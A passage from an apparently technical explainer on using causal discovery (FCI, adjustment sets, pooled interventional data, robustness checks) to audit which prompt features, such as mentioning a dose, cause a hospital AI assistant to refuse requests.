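Researchers can also analyze the two kinds of data together. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* pools them in one table, with added columns that record each row's circumstances. Researchers then run an ordinary discovery algorithm such as FCI on the table, with the constraint that nothing in the system influences the added columns. A randomized trial is a special case with one added column, which records the assigned group.

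For the hospital, let column C record a random choice for each prompt: leave it alone, make sure it mentions a dose, or make sure it doesn't. Half of the original prompts mention a dose. The original prompts can't distinguish an assistant that reacts to doses from one that reacts only to unrecorded emergencies, but the pooled table can:

| Prompts | Refused by the assistant that reacts to doses | Refused by the assistant that reacts to emergencies |
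|---|---|---|
| Left alone, dose mentioned | 20% | 20% |
| Left alone, no dose | 5% | 5% |
| Dose ensured | 20% | 12.5% |
| No dose ensured | 5% | 12.5% |

For the assistant that reacts to doses, the random choice (C) is associated with refusal (R), but not once the dose (D) is known. FCI outputs C → D → R, the same pattern as with the hospital's entry form. The other assistant refuses 12.5 per cent of prompts whatever the value of C, so C and R are independent. They become dependent when D is held fixed, because emergencies are more common among prompts that already mentioned a dose than among prompts that had one added. FCI therefore makes D a collider and outputs C → D ↔ R, where the double-headed arrow correctly indicates a latent common cause of D and R.

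The approach doesn't require knowing in advance what an intervention changes, which is useful when edits are imperfect. If adding a dose also makes prompts longer, C will be associated with length, and the graph can include an arrow from C to length. If an edit changes something unrecorded, C can remain associated with refusal even after conditioning on the recorded features.

If the assistant reacts to both doses and emergencies, an unrecorded emergency can also leave C and R dependent whether or not D is held fixed, so FCI can't separate the two explanations. The pooled analysis also requires faithfulness. The staff should therefore also compare the two edited groups directly. When the assistant reacts to both, this comparison still gives the average effect of the edit, but the pooled graph doesn't.

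## What a learned graph allows one to conclude

Whether the hospital's staff learn their graph from logs alone or from logs and edited prompts, someone has to put the result into words for people who will never see the graph. For the edge between mentioning a dose (D) and refusal (R), each of FCI's results permits a different sentence:

| Result | What an evaluator may write | What the sentence rests on | What would overturn it |
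|---|---|---|---|
| No edge | "Among prompts with the same length and profession, we found no relation between doses and refusals. We could have detected a difference of about 4 points." | A valid test with known power. Reading it as "no direct effect" also requires faithfulness. | A larger table shows a difference, or adding doses changes refusals while length and profession stay the same. |
| D ◦→ R | "Doses and refusals are related, and the other recorded features don't explain why. Doses may cause refusals, or something unrecorded may influence both." | The Markov condition, accurate labels and valid tests. | With better labels, the relation disappears once other features are held fixed. |
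| D → R | "Mentioning a dose affects whether the assistant refuses, directly or through other features." | All of the above, plus faithfulness and no selection. | Adding and removing doses leaves refusals unchanged in every group of prompts. |
| D ↔ R | "Mentioning a dose doesn't affect refusals. Something unrecorded influences both." | The same as for D → R. | Adding doses changes refusals. |

An experiment with edited prompts can't overturn the sentence for D ◦→ R, but it can replace it with a more specific one.

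A missing edge between two variables rules out a direct effect but not an indirect one. If mentioning a dose makes prompts longer and the assistant refuses long prompts, then mentioning a dose causes refusals even though the graph has no edge between the two. Sani and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant only if no path leads from it to the output, and they limit this conclusion to large samples that satisfy the Markov condition and faithfulness.

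The algorithm also affects what an evaluator can conclude. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, FCI and Greedy Equivalence Search on the same income data. PC found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect routes, such as through marital status and working hours. Greedy Equivalence Search also found the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race to income. In FCI's graph, marital status was the only one of four sensitive attributes with a fully directed path to income. Zanna and colleagues would let an analyst write that no race-related pathway "was identified under this specification", but not that race has no influence on income.

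### What people want to use the graph for

The staff don't need a graph to predict refusals. They can fit an ordinary statistical model to all the features. A feature with the edge D ↔ R can predict refusals just as well as one with D → R, as long as users keep writing the same kinds of prompts.

A PAG is enough for choosing what to test next. Malinsky (2024) notes in *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* that researchers who screen many candidates usually want few false edges, because following up on each one is expensive. Prompts are easy to edit, so the staff can tolerate more false edges. They should start with the features that FCI marks as definite or possible causes, and add a few that have no edge.

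**Estimating an effect size.** A PAG has no numbers on its arrows. To work out from logs how much a dose changes the refusal rate, the staff need an adjustment set, which is a set of features Z such that:

P(R | D set to d) = Σ P(R | D = d, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z

Perković, Textor and colleagues (2016), in *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes*, prove that a PAG guarantees this equation exactly when three conditions hold:

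- Every path by which D might cause R starts with a visible arrow out of D. An arrow is visible if the pattern of edges around it rules out a latent common cause of its two ends.
- Z contains no feature that may lie on a causal path from D to R, and no possible effect of such a feature.
- Z blocks every non-causal path between D and R.

If the first condition fails, no set of recorded features is sufficient. The edge D ◦→ R, which is expected for most prompt features, always fails it. Some definite arrows also fail it, such as the one from the ring of four variables, because a latent common cause is still possible.

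Suppose the staff are luckier. Length is linked to mentioning a dose but not to stating a profession, and is independent of refusal given both. The arrow from dose to refusal is then visible, and profession alone is an adjustment set. Half of the prompts state a profession. Three quarters of these mention a dose, compared with a quarter of the others. The refusal rates are:

| | No dose | Dose |
|---|---|---|
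| No profession | 5% | 15% |
| Profession | 25% | 35% |
| All prompts, as observed | 10% | 30% |
| All prompts, adjusted for profession | 15% | 25% |

Mentioning a dose causes only 10 points of the observed 20-point difference. The other 10 points arise because people who state a profession mention doses more often, and this assistant also refuses those people more often.

Liu and colleagues use the same criterion in COAT to find adjustment sets among the extracted features. Perković and colleagues assume no selection, so the method doesn't suit a table that contains only rated conversations. If the staff can still query the assistant, an experiment gives the effect without requiring any of these conditions.

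**Auditing for an improper influence.** An auditor who wants to know whether a writer's nationality affects refusals can run FCI without access to the model. A definite arrow is a good reason to investigate, but the graph can't show whether an influence is improper. If stating a profession changes refusals only because professionals write in more technical detail, auditors may disagree about whether that is acceptable. As Zanna and colleagues point out, deciding whether an influence is improper can require a normative judgement as well as a statistical one.

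A graph over prompt features describes what happens when someone edits prompts while the model stays the same, but it doesn't show what retraining would do. It can suggest training examples, such as pairs of prompts that differ only in the dose, but the staff would have to collect new replies from the retrained model to find out whether the training worked.

A learned graph can't help describe the model's internals. Suppose one assistant refuses certain prompts because of its training, while another never receives them because a keyword filter blocks them and returns a standard refusal. If both refuse each prompt at the same rate, FCI can't tell them apart. Sani and colleagues consider a graph useful insofar as it captures some of a network's "inner workings", but only evidence from inside the network could show that it does.

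### Why a missing edge is weak evidence

Low statistical power, cancelling effects and exact relations between columns can each remove a true edge from the learned graph. The missing edge then looks the same as one that is missing because the assistant ignores the feature.

Many safety and fairness claims depend on an edge being absent from the graph, such as "claiming to be a nurse doesn't get people past the assistant's refusals" and "the assistant treats all nationalities alike". A false edge usually leads to an experiment that exposes the mistake, but people tend to stop looking when the graph shows no influence, even if that is wrong.

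Malinsky proposes a test that assumes a dependence of at least δ, rather than independence, and deletes the edge only if the data show that the dependence is smaller. In one simulated example with 6,400 rows, the true graph had 30 of 45 possible edges. Standard PC kept 19 edges, and the version with reversed tests kept 38.

For refusals, the staff can choose δ in percentage points. Suppose they have 5,000 prompts, half of which state a profession, and the refusal rate is about 10 per cent. The rates with and without a profession differ by 0.5 points, and the staff are willing to ignore differences below 2 points. The reversed test deletes the edge if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −2 and 2:

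| Prompts | 90% confidence interval | Usual test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent prompts | −0.9 to 1.9 points | Deletes the edge | Deletes the edge |
| 5,000 prompts from 100 templates, worth about 320 independent ones | −5.0 to 6.0 points | Deletes the edge | Keeps the edge |

The reversed test also keeps an edge when an exact relation leaves nothing to compare, provided the software doesn't treat an undefined result as zero. It doesn't help when effects cancel, because the association really is close to zero.

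Every edge deletion is based on a test, so an evaluator can report the test's result instead of the missing edge. Reporting that "the refusal rates differed by 0.5 points, give or take 5.5" makes clear that the data don't establish equal treatment, whereas reporting "no edge" hides this.

### The same assistant on different prompts

A graph can also be right for one collection of prompts and wrong for another. Suppose the assistant refuses 30 per cent of prompts that mention a dose without stating a profession, and 5 per cent of all others. Both the hospital's clinicians and the public use it. In both groups, half of the prompts mention a dose, whether or not the writer states a profession. The groups differ only in how often people state one:

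| | Clinicians | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that state a profession | 98% | 10% |
| Refused, no dose | 5% | 5% |
| Refused, dose | 5.5% | 27.5% |
| Usual result with 5,000 prompts | No edge between D and R | D ◦→ R |

With 5,000 independent prompts from clinicians, the test misses the half-point difference about 87 per cent of the time, and FCI then deletes the edge. An evaluator who studied only clinicians' prompts might conclude that doses don't affect this assistant's responses, which would be badly wrong for prompts from the public.

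The refusal rates for each combination of dose and profession are more likely than the graph to carry over to other populations. If refusal depends only on these two features, the average effect of a dose in any population is 25 points times the share of prompts that don't state a profession. In a group where 40 per cent don't, the effect is 10 points. The evaluator should therefore publish these rates alongside the graph.

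A graph also applies only to one version of the model and one system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. If the hospital's system prompt tells the model that all users are clinicians, an outsider who queries the same model without those instructions is studying a different assistant. The graph also depends on the rule used to label answers. If a dose's only effect is to make the assistant answer "please ask your pharmacist" more often, the graph will have an edge from dose to refusal only if the rule counts that answer as a refusal.

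Zanna and colleagues propose recording such conditions on a Causal Card, a form that accompanies a claim when the technical team shares it with others. The card lists the population and intended use, the causal model, its assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds under other reasonable models. It also includes a rating of the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Each rating applies to a single claim, because edges in the same graph can differ in how well they are supported.

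### Checks that need no known graph

*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) evaluates learned graphs of heart failure data against one obtained from experts. Nobody has comparable expertise on why a particular assistant refuses requests, so the staff need checks that don't require a correct graph.

Resampling whole templates shows whether an edge depends on a few unusual templates. When the staff draw 100 templates with replacement from a set of 100, they miss any given template 37 per cent of the time. An edge that exists only because of one template will therefore be missing from more than a third of the graphs. Sani and colleagues counted → and ◦→ together when they measured edge stability. The staff should count them separately, because an edge can appear in every graph but be → in some and ◦→ in others, which mean different things.

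Planting irrelevant features shows how readily the procedure produces false edges. The staff can add 100 columns of coin tosses and test each against refusal at the 5 per cent level. About five should appear related to refusal by chance. The tosses must vary at the same level as the real features, so for a feature that the template fixes, the staff should toss once per template and copy the result to all its prompts. In the earlier example with 100 templates, a test that ignored the templates would then find about 62 related columns instead of five. With a separate toss for each prompt, the same test would find only about five, and the staff would miss the fault.

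This check can't detect latent common causes, because a coin toss has none. It also provides no information about missing edges.

**Comparing graphs learned on different columns** can reveal errors that persist however many times the data are resampled. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) notes that FCI allows for unmeasured variables, so if its assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, leaving out columns may make the graph less informative but shouldn't make it contradict the full graph.

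The earlier example with milligrams and tablets shows how a contradiction can arise. Because stating a profession (P) changes the form of the dose (U) but not the refusal rate, FCI outputs P ◦→ U ↔ R. Now suppose the staff also recorded whether a prompt mentions a child (K) and whether it names a second medicine (M). The two are independent of each other, both make people more likely to give a dose, and neither affects refusals in any other way. FCI then produces:

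```
columns P, U, R:      P ◦→ U ↔ R               the dose doesn't cause refusals
columns K, M, U, R:   K ◦→ U ←◦ M,  U → R      the dose causes refusals
```

At least one of these graphs must be wrong, and the staff can see this without knowing the true graph. Collecting more prompts wouldn't remove the contradiction, because P and refusal are exactly independent.

Faller and colleagues prove that comparing graphs learned from different sets of columns can expose errors in FCI's output. Their main experiments used a different algorithm, RCD, which assumes linear effects and, like FCI, allows for latent common causes. They scored its output on 100 simulated datasets by how often the graphs disagreed about an effect. Datasets with more disagreement tended to have more errors in the graph learned from all the columns, with a partial correlation of 0.52 after controlling for the density of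 the true graph. When they used the score to choose between two settings of RCD, they picked the better setting, or an equally good one, for 72 per cent of the datasets.

Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. If the text is a common cause of every column, FCI outputs a complete graph for every subset of columns, and these graphs never contradict one another. False edges caused by labelling errors can pass for the same reason. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for how much disagreement is acceptable.

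Ninad and colleagues developed related agreement scores for summaries such as a formality score. The agreement scores measure whether independences among the summaries match those among the underlying components, again without a known graph. Their program, Adag, adjusts the summary until its agreement score is good enough. The staff could use this to decide whether one formality score is sufficient or they need separate columns for slang and clinical terms.

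**Held-out interventions** are the strongest of these checks because they test the graph's causal claims. The staff learn the graph, write down its predictions, then edit prompts that they did not use for learning. Adding a dose should change the refusal rate for at least some prompts if the edge is D → R, but not if it is D ↔ R. D ◦→ R predicts neither result, so a graph with only such edges can't fail this check.

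The test should include randomly chosen missing edges, with the features that separated each pair held fixed during the edits. If the staff test only arrows, they can find false causes but not missed ones. Even if they test 20 missing edges and find no effect, up to 14 per cent of all missing edges could be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. Each edit also needs enough prompts. With a standard error of 1 point, as for 1,000 prompts in the factorial experiment, the staff would often miss an effect of 2 points.

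Formal guarantees for learning from interventions have the same weakness. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) proves that, when each experiment changes a single variable, the probability of getting any edge wrong is at most α plus the probability that the tests miss a real effect. Researchers can set α as low as they like, but the probability of missing an effect depends on the size of the effects and the amount of data.
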